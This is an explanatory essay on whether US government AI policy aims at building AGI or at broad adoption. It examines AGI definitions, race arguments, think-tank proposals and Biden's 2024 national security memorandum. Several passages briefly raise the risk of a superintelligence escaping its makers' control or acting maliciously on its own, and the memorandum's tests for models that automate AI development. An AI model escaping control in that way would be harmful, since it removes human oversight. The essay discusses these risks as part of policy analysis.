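# How far US government AI strategy aims at AGI rather than broad adoption

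## What would it mean for a government to aim at AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Several American companies are trying to build it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, still describes its mission in *built for broad benefit* (2026) as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Federal officials mostly use other words, such as "AI", "leadership" and "winning". The Trump administration titled its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*. Its first chapter, in AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and to lead in applying them. The plan also identifies slow adoption as what is holding AI back. "Most powerful" could describe AGI or just whichever commercial model currently scores best.

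It is unclear whether the government wants AGI, or mainly wants existing AI used, sold abroad and built at home. Discussing this requires a few more terms. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Trump administration has used the capitalised "Super Intelligence" differently since September 2026, as a name for all AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose model near the best performance available at the time, and frontier laboratories are the companies that build such models. Compute means the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI. Adoption is the use of existing AI by agencies, firms and the public, and economists call its spread through an economy diffusion.

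### What counts as AGI

No federal strategy document is based on a definition of AGI, and the published definitions use different measures. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes paid work the measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. Each counts for 10% of the score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things.

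A model with perfect marks on everything except memory storage would score 90% and fail this test. With good enough notes to consult, it might still outperform people at most paid work and so pass OpenAI's. Suppose a federal agency funded research into models that learn permanently from experience, with no product planned. The agency would be working on one of the main missing pieces of AGI under the psychological definition, but under the economic definition its work would count only if it led to systems that did more jobs. A programme to build software that could replace workers in most occupations would count under the economic definition but not necessarily under the psychological one, because Hendrycks and colleagues expressly decline to measure economic know-how or predict automation.

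In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026) reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, and by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. If Huang and Brockman are right, any department that buys a subscription to Astra has acquired AGI, and aiming at AGI no longer differs from adopting AI.

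*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that more evidence about what models can do will not end this dispute, because the definitions measure different things. Whoever sets the definition also influences when regulation starts and what public research gets priority. There is some direct evidence that the definition affects policy advice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, cites 2024 war games in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

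A government should probably count as aiming at AGI if it tries to bring about AI with general ability well beyond that of any product now sold, whatever officials call it. Officials can mention AGI in a speech without having this aim, and can pursue it through a strategy that never uses the term.

### What federal law and policy can commit to

Federal law is little help here because its definition of AI does not depend on how capable a system is. Section 9401(3) of title 15, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people set, makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and frontier models both qualify, and so would a superintelligence, at least while people set its objectives. An instruction to "promote AI" under this definition is as consistent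 with buying better scheduling software as with building AGI.

Another federal definition, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, comes a little closer. It includes systems "designed to think or act like a human", according to the text reproduced on Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* page. But this describes what a system is designed to do, so a fairly weak chatbot could qualify. When the Biden administration wanted to single out advanced systems, it wrote a separate definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. That definition required at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and high performance at dangerous tasks, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Officials can evidently write a threshold for advanced AI when they need one, but this one was meant to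 identify dangerous models, and a model could meet it without being generally intelligent.

The force of a phrase in a federal document depends on the kind of document. An executive order binds executive agencies, but only within the powers and money Congress has already given them, and the next president can revoke it, as President Trump did with Executive Order 14110. National security memoranda are similar presidential directives on defence, intelligence and related matters, sometimes with classified parts. Strategies and agency plans are weaker. The 2025 Action Plan consists largely of "Recommended Policy Actions", many of them for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates much of federal AI policy, and for the Commerce Department. A recommendation has practical force once somebody turns it into an order, a rule, a contract or a budget request.

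Congress permits or orders a programme through one law, an authorisation, and provides the money through another, an appropriation. Authorisations often pass with no appropriation, or with a much smaller one than they allowed. An agency with a presidential order but no new appropriation has to use its existing budget, if the law lets it. The drafters of a plan can therefore include a sentence about AI dominance while giving up almost nothing, but an appropriation for a named AGI programme would require majorities in both chambers to give up something else.

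### Why the choice of aim matters

It matters whether a government aims at AGI or at broad adoption because the two aims call for different policies. They also rest on quite different accounts of how a technology makes a country powerful.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case for adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Wellisz (2024) reviewed for the International Monetary Fund in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding argues that the country that spreads general-purpose technologies most widely gains the most from them, even if another country invented them. These technologies, such as electricity, have uses in nearly every sector and raise growth over decades as firms reorganise around them. The conventional view is that a country rises by dominating a few leading industries and profiting from being first. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding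 (2024) applies his argument to AI by separating innovation capacity, the ability to produce advances new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them across many productive processes. He finds China much weaker at diffusion than the usual talk of its AI prowess suggests. On this account, the United States could build the first AGI and still fall behind a country that put ordinary AI to better use.

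The opposing argument is that AGI would be unlike electricity because its first owner could gain a decisive lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out this argument in stages. First, AI systems become able to do most AI research themselves. Progress then depends mainly on how good a developer's existing AI is, so the leader pulls further ahead. The leader uses this advantage to develop weapons and defences, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Finally, it can use threats or force to stop everyone else's AI programmes, which makes its position permanent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough.

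If all of that is true, a lead of a few months at the frontier is worth more than any amount of adoption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses "AGI Racing" for the resulting view that a government, usually the American one, should race to AGI, though it notes that any AI powerful enough to confer the decisive advantage would do. The paper also observes that a race has a defined end point, which is why nobody speaks of a "GDP race". Adoption has no such end point either, so officials who talk of a race while measuring success by the number of firms using AI are using the word loosely.

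The decisive-lead argument depends on every one of its stages, and each is open to doubt. It also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which many people who otherwise share the forecast reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concedes that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt. It also warns that at most one party can win a race, that the winner might not be the United States, and that racing could push states to automate nuclear decisions.

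The advantage of building AGI first depends a good deal on how quickly it would spread. Sarma and colleagues point out that electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it, a lag long enough for followers to overtake an inventor. They also give reasons to expect a shorter lag for AI: cloud services can deliver software almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. More than two years later, the Action Plan still described slow adoption in large organisations as a problem. The argument that AI might help deploy itself is harder to rebut with historical cases, because no earlier technology could do that.

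A government persuaded by Ding would focus on training, technical standards, its own purchasing and exports. One persuaded by the decisive-lead argument would concentrate compute and talent in a few projects and guard the results closely. Both would also want more power plants, chips and data centres, and both might cut regulation, so it is hard to tell from these policies which argument has persuaded a government.

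### Five tests

A government's AI policies can do four different things. Pursuing AGI means making it a government goal, with its own programme and funding. Enabling AGI means helping private companies that pursue it, whatever the government's reason. Preparing for AGI means planning, testing or legislating in case it arrives, without trying to build it. Promoting adoption means getting people to use existing AI. One administration can do all four in different departments, so the tests have to apply to each policy separately.

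1. **Stated aim.** Do directives or laws name AGI, or a level of ability that amounts to it, as something the government wants to bring about? A prediction that AGI is coming does not pass.
2. **A dedicated programme.** Does some office have the job of reaching that level, with a person in charge and milestones that describe what the system must be able to do?
3. **Money.** Has Congress appropriated funds for that purpose, or has an agency committed existing funds to it? Private investment that officials announce at a press conference does not count.
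4. **Conditions attached to support.** What must a company deliver in return for federal help? A requirement to reach a level of ability points to AGI, while a requirement to create jobs or serve many customers points elsewhere.
5. **Preparation.** Are agencies planning for AGI, testing for signs of it or drafting laws about it? A pass shows that officials take the possibility seriously. It is not evidence that they want to build AGI, any more than flood planning is evidence of wanting a flood.

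The second, third and fourth tests deserve more weight than the first because they measure a government's priorities by its spending and actions.

Suppose the Energy Department leases federal land to a company for a very large data centre and guarantees part of its construction loan. The building would look the same whatever the reason for the subsidy, so the test of stated aim depends on the award documents. The project fails if they cite jobs, grid investment and cheaper computing for American business, even if the tenant is a frontier laboratory that talks about AGI constantly. It passes if they describe the site as the place where the United States will build a system able to do most scientific research unaided.

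The programme test depends on who in government is waiting for the result. A loan office that checks construction deadlines and repayments has no AGI programme. A project director who reports to the energy secretary on whether the latest model has met its research milestones probably does. The loan guarantee is public support, but if it is open to any company with a viable data centre, it doesn't pass the money test, because Congress has paid for data centres rather than AGI. Money from a budget line reserved for reaching the research milestones would count.

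The conditions the government sets are the most informative part of the case. Suppose the company must finish by 2029, buy American equipment and pay for its own electricity. The government is then enabling AGI if the company is trying to build it, but none of these conditions depend on the company succeeding. Suppose instead that the company must reserve a fifth of its compute for a federal training run, meet an agreed level of ability and give the government first use of the resulting model. The government then looks much more like it is pursuing AGI, even if AGI never appears in the documents.

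Evidence that a government is preparing for AGI would come from different terms. These might include a duty to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examine new systems before release, or an agreed procedure for cutting off a model that behaves dangerously. A cautious government could attach those terms even to a data centre it had subsidised purely for the jobs.

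## Who in the United States says the country is racing to AGI?

Most Americans who talk about a race to AGI work outside the executive branch. Some run companies trying to build it. Others advise Congress or write essays and memos they hope a president will read. Readers can easily mistake their claims for federal policy, especially when the claims come from a commission with an official-sounding name.

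### What the laboratories say they are building

OpenAI's charter commits the company to trying to build AGI itself, though the company would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build it. OpenAI has not defined AGI consistently. The charter defines it in terms of paid work, the 2024 web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "generally smarter than humans", and by October 2026 OpenAI's home page described it as "a system that can solve human-level problems". Plenty of software already on sale could meet that last description. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI reworded its mission six times over nine years of tax filings, and that the last change removed every reference to safety, though OpenAI still uses safety language online.

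In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim beyond it to superintelligence. He has since qualified that aim. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), he and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They hope to get other laboratories to agree to such limits, with safeguards required before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, so they evidently don't see this work as a matter for companies alone.

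Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tends to write about "powerful AI" instead of AGI. According to *Against racing to AGI*, he means agents smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and he thought they could arrive "as early as 2026". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated in early 2025 that human-level AI was three to five years away. Researchers at his company had proposed dividing AGI into levels based on the share of skilled adults a system can match or beat. A "virtuoso" system would perform at the level of the top 1% across a wide range of mental tasks.

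Meta set up a laboratory in 2025 to pursue superintelligence. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" were important. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this as an example of race talk. Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the vaguer purpose of understanding the true nature of the universe.

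### What they asked Washington for

In early 2025 the federal government invited public comments on what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI's reply in March mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, to increase the government's use of AI, and to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

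In its submission to the US government, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for federal testing of models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI labs, and faster adoption by government agencies. It also called for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027.

In its submission, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited forecasts of "weak" AGI, able to replace much of the work people do at a computer, as early as 2026, and of "strong" AGI, which would include robots able to assemble a car from written instructions, in 2030. It argued that, with AGI that close, the government should monitor frontier AI development in real time. It proposed creating a round-the-clock operations centre under the National Security Council and using the Defense Production Act to make companies hand over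 current information. It also wanted "Special Compute Zones" on federal land for data centres of five gigawatts or more, and a few general-purpose models approved for use across the whole government.

Between them, the companies and the think tank asked the government to enable AGI, prepare for it and promote adoption. None of the three asked for a federal project to build AGI, even though two expected some form of it within about two years. The companies had reason not to, since a federal project might compete with them or absorb them. The think tank had no such stake. It expected citizens and firms with AGI to overwhelm courts and regulators with filings, so it concluded that agencies needed to adopt AI as quickly as everyone else and recommended a lot of ordinary procurement reform.

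### Calls for a state AGI programme

A smaller group wanted the government to do much more. The most widely read was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who held no office and spoke for no institution. His essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, argued mostly from the trend that models had improved fairly predictably as developers added compute and found more efficient methods. Extending that trend, he found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He thought no start-up could be trusted with what came next, and expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also called for a build-out of compute and power costing on the order of a trillion dollars.

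Aschenbrenner used the risk of losing control of superintelligence, which worried him, as an argument for racing. A "healthy lead", he wrote, would let the United States give up some of its advantage to work on safety at the critical moment, and then offer China a deal from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions this reasoning. China would have to do nothing while the United States approached a decisive advantage, and then either accept American terms or lose a war whose damage the United States could bear. An American monopoly might also suit a would-be dictator at home. And the plan only makes sense if whoever is ahead slows down for safety, despite the temptation to press on.

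The essay reportedly had readers in policy circles, but its clearest result so far is the hedge fund Aschenbrenner started. By May 2026 the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion and invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

In its annual report of November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. No other official body had proposed this so bluntly. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and party leaders in both chambers choose its twelve members. It can hold hearings and make recommendations, but it cannot fund a programme or order an agency to start one. If Congress had followed the recommendation, the result would have passed the tests of stated aim, dedicated programme and money.

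The Commission's proposal was more modest than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. It called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. This would have been a very large purchase from existing firms, whereas the Manhattan Project was a secret effort under army command. The Commission did not specify a budget or the level of performance at which the programme would be finished. The recommendation came from a chapter on competition with China in AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, which is better evidence of a broad technological rivalry than of a Chinese race to AGI.

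Two months later, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman judged in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the proposal had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. They wrote that the dominant view in American politics was still that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. The Trump administration did use the Manhattan Project comparison for its Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for AI in science.

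A third call came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private non-profit that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded after chairing a congressional commission on AI. Its January 2025 memo to the incoming president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, recommended pursuing several AGI "moonshots" at once. One would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington. A general would run it and the president's AI czar would oversee it, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 covid vaccine programme. The memo also proposed a national infrastructure bank to lend to and invest in AGI projects, and asked for plans to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" other countries' AGI systems if they threatened the United States.

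Its evidence was a comparison of the two countries. The United States led in frontier models and chips, and had attracted almost nine times as much private AI investment as China in 2023. China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States. China also had two institutes in Beijing that openly aimed to achieve AGI, while the United States had "no explicitly named national AGI program".

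This last contrast is accurate, but two research institutes are not a national crash programme. Zhu Songchun, who heads one of them, doubts that scaling up language models will produce AGI at all and thinks it needs a body and contact with the physical world, as Transformer points out. The memo's claim that several moonshots would be affordable, because AGI is "not a pure hardware game", also looks optimistic given the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres, and the memo gave no total cost.

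The organisation also used "AGI" rather loosely. It described AGI as the next general-purpose technology, the category Ding uses to argue for diffusion, and it wanted new funding to supply civilian agencies with a full range of AI. Some of this would normally count as adoption. The memo's plan for the Washington cluster relied on an AI czar, but David Sacks, who took that job, defined winning differently, as the world running on American technology.

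People without an organisation behind them have also supported the idea. In the Washington Examiner's *The US must step up its artificial general intelligence game*, Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, distinguished the race to AGI from the race to spread AI through the economy. He was certain the United States would win the second, which he thought mattered most for growth, but was less sure about AGI. He thought compute was only about half of what AGI required, and that the laboratories were neglecting new kinds of algorithm and accurate models of the physical world. He therefore wanted the government to fund research that companies were not doing, and the Defense Department to provide useful data. His case for federal involvement is more specific than the Manhattan Project analogy because it identifies work the market might leave undone, but he gave little evidence that the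 laboratories were neglecting that work.

### Whose race is it?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race with China to superintelligence is largely a fiction created by American actors, many of whom gain from it. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke write that a race to AGI does exist, but that it is between American companies.

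Amadori and colleagues quote an early Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The pitch applies to companies the argument that a country could gain a decisive lead in AI.

An article in Transformer gives examples of who gains from talk of a race. It draws on a 2026 paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. The day after President Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a defence contractor, bought a full-page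 newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War".

The same argument is common in Congress. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the exchange as part of a wider pattern of politicians giving up domestic rules in the name of an arms race.

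Most of these examples concern AI in general, though. Cruz and Cantwell were not necessarily thinking of AGI, and neither was Zuckerberg when he told senators in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. The examples show that competition with China is a very useful argument in Washington, but they are weaker evidence that companies have persuaded officials to pursue AGI. The people making the argument also want incompatible policies. Anthropic invokes China to ask for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia calls the controls misguided and says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

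Government officials also promoted the idea of a race. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, attributes that framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as a matter of national security. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how US policy came to have two aims: promoting American companies' ability to pursue AGI, and slowing China down. If he is right, the government partly adopted the companies' race to AGI as its own goal, without setting up an AGI programme.

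Whether a claim is true does not depend on who profits from it, and the Transformer article accepts that some advocates are sincere. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case therefore rests on the evidence about China. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. The latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI, but only to say that China will explore ways of developing it. China has also made no concerted move to centralise compute, though any serious state project on the American model of AGI would need to. A secret programme is possible, but one that size would be hard to hide, particularly for a country short of advanced chips. The evidence that China was not racing to AGI as of early 2026 seems fairly good.

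### Can a country afford to wait?

Evidence about China's current intentions does not rule out a later change. Aschenbrenner feared what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised. Power plants and data centres take years to build, so a country that waits for proof of a race might already have lost by the time it gets it. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while American electricity output had barely grown since 2008. It thinks China might already lead in AI if the United States had not restricted chip sales. Some of the ambition already exists in China, where Alibaba's chief executive has named AGI as the company's primary objective.

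Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of this. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He also says that people who think superintelligence is a fantasy will still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and will support some of the same policies.

This seems to me the right way to limit the reply as well.

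The danger of a late start is a good reason to build power plants and protect a lead in chips, which will be useful whatever AI turns out to do. It is a weaker reason for a crash programme, because it might provoke the mobilisation its supporters fear.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyze this problem in *Against racing to AGI*. They imagine two powers that can each race or hold back, and score the outcomes. The scores only rank the outcomes. They start with scores that reflect the case for racing, then lower some to account for the dangers of a race and their doubts about a decisive lead.

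| Outcome | Case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |

With the original scores, each side does better by racing: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other side races too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race because haste makes several catastrophes more likely, including war and the loss of control over AI. They also lower the score for racing alone because a lead may not last. Progress might come in steps too small to give anyone dominance, foreign spies could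 steal a finished model, and a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the data centre.

After these changes, racing against a restrained rival scores the same as holding back, so two powers that trust each other can both hold back. But if the rival races, racing still scores 1 and holding back scores 0, so a power that expects its rival to race should race too. The conclusion that nobody should race therefore depends on being able to influence the rival, through cooperation or deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than losing to a rival. Including it could push the score for a mutual race below 0, and then holding back would be better even against a rival who is certain to race.

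In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by starting from the racers' main premise, that superintelligence would give its owner total military dominance. If that is true, rivals would have a strong reason to attack a state before it built superintelligence. Such a system would also endanger the state that built it, because anything powerful enough to defeat another state might escape its makers' control or let a few people take over their own government. Both dangers grow with the military advantage that racers expect. This argument works well against Aschenbrenner, but less well against someone who expects AGI to bring only a large economic advantage.

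Specialists in international security disagree more than these two papers might suggest. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition invites disaster. James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. A January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is sceptical about the decisive lead because Chinese laboratories are close enough behind to follow, and the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. It suggests talking instead about winning "the AI future", a goal with no end point, which a government could pursue largely through adoption.

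## Did the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum aim at AGI?

President Biden signed the first national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, a few weeks before the U.S.-China Commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI. National Security Memorandum 25 gave orders to nearly every agency that deals with defence, intelligence, energy or diplomacy. Most of the orders were meant either to get those agencies to use the best commercial models or to help American companies keep making them. The public text does not use the term AGI or assign anyone to build it.

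The memorandum also has a classified annex, so the public text can't fully settle whether it aimed at AGI. The annex covers further sensitive subjects, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The officials behind the memorandum have since said mostly that agencies were too slow to use the AI they could already buy, which would be odd if they also had a secret AGI programme.

### What Biden ordered

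The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards; and to keep building an international framework for governing AI.

The memorandum's opening section explains why this was urgent. Algorithms and chip efficiency were improving, corporate investment and training data were growing, and these trends showed little sign of stopping. It concludes only that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", whereas four months earlier Aschenbrenner had extrapolated much the same trends to AGI by 2027.

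The memorandum defined a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. This standard is relative, so a model that met it in 2024 would probably fail it today. It also could not show whether AGI had arrived, because some model would be at the cutting edge both before and after.

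The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that the memorandum concentrates on frontier models and mostly leaves out older kinds of AI, such as face recognition.

Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every legal power they had to bring AI specialists into the country. He gave White House economists 180 days to study the market for these specialists.

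The memorandum required defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated computing facilities. The White House chief of staff was to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines. The National Science Foundation was to share computing resources with universities and others who could not otherwise get them.

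The memorandum gave intelligence officials 90 days to review whether their priorities covered foreign threats to American AI companies, and 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. The government committee that screens foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques or a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), called foreign spying on the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority".

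The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested before release. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to do the same for nuclear and radiological knowledge.

The memorandum's most detailed orders concern agencies' own use of AI. They cover hiring, training, procurement, security approval and the sharing of models between agencies, along with chief AI officers and a companion framework listing forbidden and high-risk uses. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), the speech that launched the memorandum, Biden's national security adviser said America could have the best models and still lose the advantage to competitors who deployed theirs faster. His argument is close to Ding's about diffusion, but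 it concerns armies and spy agencies instead of economies.

### The five tests, clause by clause

The memorandum fails the test of stated aim, but this is the closest call, and the absence of the term "AGI" does not settle it. Section 2(a) makes it policy to lead the world's development of AI, and section 3.1(d) says the country must keep building the most sophisticated AI chips and the most advanced data centres. Section 1(e) predicts that AI may become more general. Together, these clauses could amount to wanting America to reach AGI first, if the frontier is heading there. But none of them names a level of ability that the government wants to bring about. Section 2(c) measures success by technological preeminence and leadership on international norms, and the country could have both without AGI.

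Two clauses somewhat resemble a dedicated AGI programme. Section 3.1(e)(iii) gave the Energy Department 180 days to start a pilot project on "federated" AI, which draws on separate systems and data sources, at the scale that frontier models need. Section 4.1(k) called for guidance from defence and intelligence leaders on jointly developing and buying general-purpose AI. The pilot was to evaluate performance and efficiency, and the joint work was to let agencies share tools. Neither had a milestone for what an AI system must be able to do. Section 6 created a coordination group to harmonise how agencies buy, approve and use AI.

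The memorandum came with no appropriations, and section 8(b) makes everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations". Section 3.1(e)(v) told agencies to invest in AI under their existing powers. CSIS compares the document with NSC-68, the 1950 strategy paper that recommended a huge arms build-up against the Soviet Union, but notes that the AI memorandum proposed no such build-up and that the White House could do little to fund data centres without Congress. Sullivan complained in his speech that federal spending on non-defence research had just fallen significantly.

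Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, seemed fairly content with this arrangement. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), a public conversation that December, the interviewer Gregory Allen said that four large companies planned to spend $300 billion on AI data centres and energy in 2025. Buchanan replied, "Aren't you glad the government's not paying for it?"

The memorandum also attached only light conditions to federal help. Companies stood to gain easier visas, faster permits and warnings about foreign spies. Section 3.3 called for voluntary testing of their models, and no clause required those models to reach any level of ability in return for the help. The help therefore enabled companies to pursue AGI without requiring them to do so.

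The memorandum does pass the test of preparation. Section 3.3(e)(i) gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour on its own, or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities". A model that could automate this would be doing some of the work of AI researchers, which is the first step in the argument that a country could gain a decisive lead. Officials evidently thought such a model might come soon enough to be worth testing for, and they listed it as a danger. Section 3.3(e)(iii) added benchmarks for general reasoning, science, mathematics and coding, and section 3.3(e)(v) required a report on the test results to the president at least once a year.

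Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Its 90-day deadlines expired two days later, and its 180-day deadlines, including the one for testing two models, expired in April 2025. Most of its orders were therefore left to the Trump administration to carry out. In the summer of 2025, Sullivan said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that the Trump administration had not discarded the memorandum. It remained in place until it was replaced in June 2026.

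### The policies around it

The memorandum was one of several Biden policies on advanced AI, and most of the others had shorter lives.

| Policy | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022, with later additions | Barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them | Trump kept the basic controls but allowed sales of some chips, including Nvidia's H20 in 2025 |
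| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and gave agencies many tasks on AI's use and risks | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 13 January 2025 | Set worldwide licensing rules for advanced chips, with limits on how many most countries could buy | The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply |
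| Order on AI data centres, 14 January 2025 | Told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for large data centres | Trump revoked it in July 2025 but continued to offer federal land |

Executive Order 14110 was much broader than the memorandum it commissioned, with sections on health care, hiring and housing. Its reporting rule came closest to regulating frontier models, but was not very demanding. Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, that one chief executive estimated compliance took about one day of one employee's time a year.

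The chip controls were a far bigger step, and officials have given different accounts of AGI's part in them. In 2022 the government justified them by citing China's military use of advanced chips, including in nuclear weapons work. CSIS argues that some allies thought this too little to explain reversing 25 years of trade policy, and that the 2024 memorandum finally made clear the larger reason, which was the strategic importance of frontier AI. When Allen asked Buchanan whether frontier AI had been on his mind in 2022, Buchanan said he had long been convinced of its importance but would not speak for his colleagues. A year later, he told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said the same of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law subsidising American chip factories, which he called a supply chain policy.

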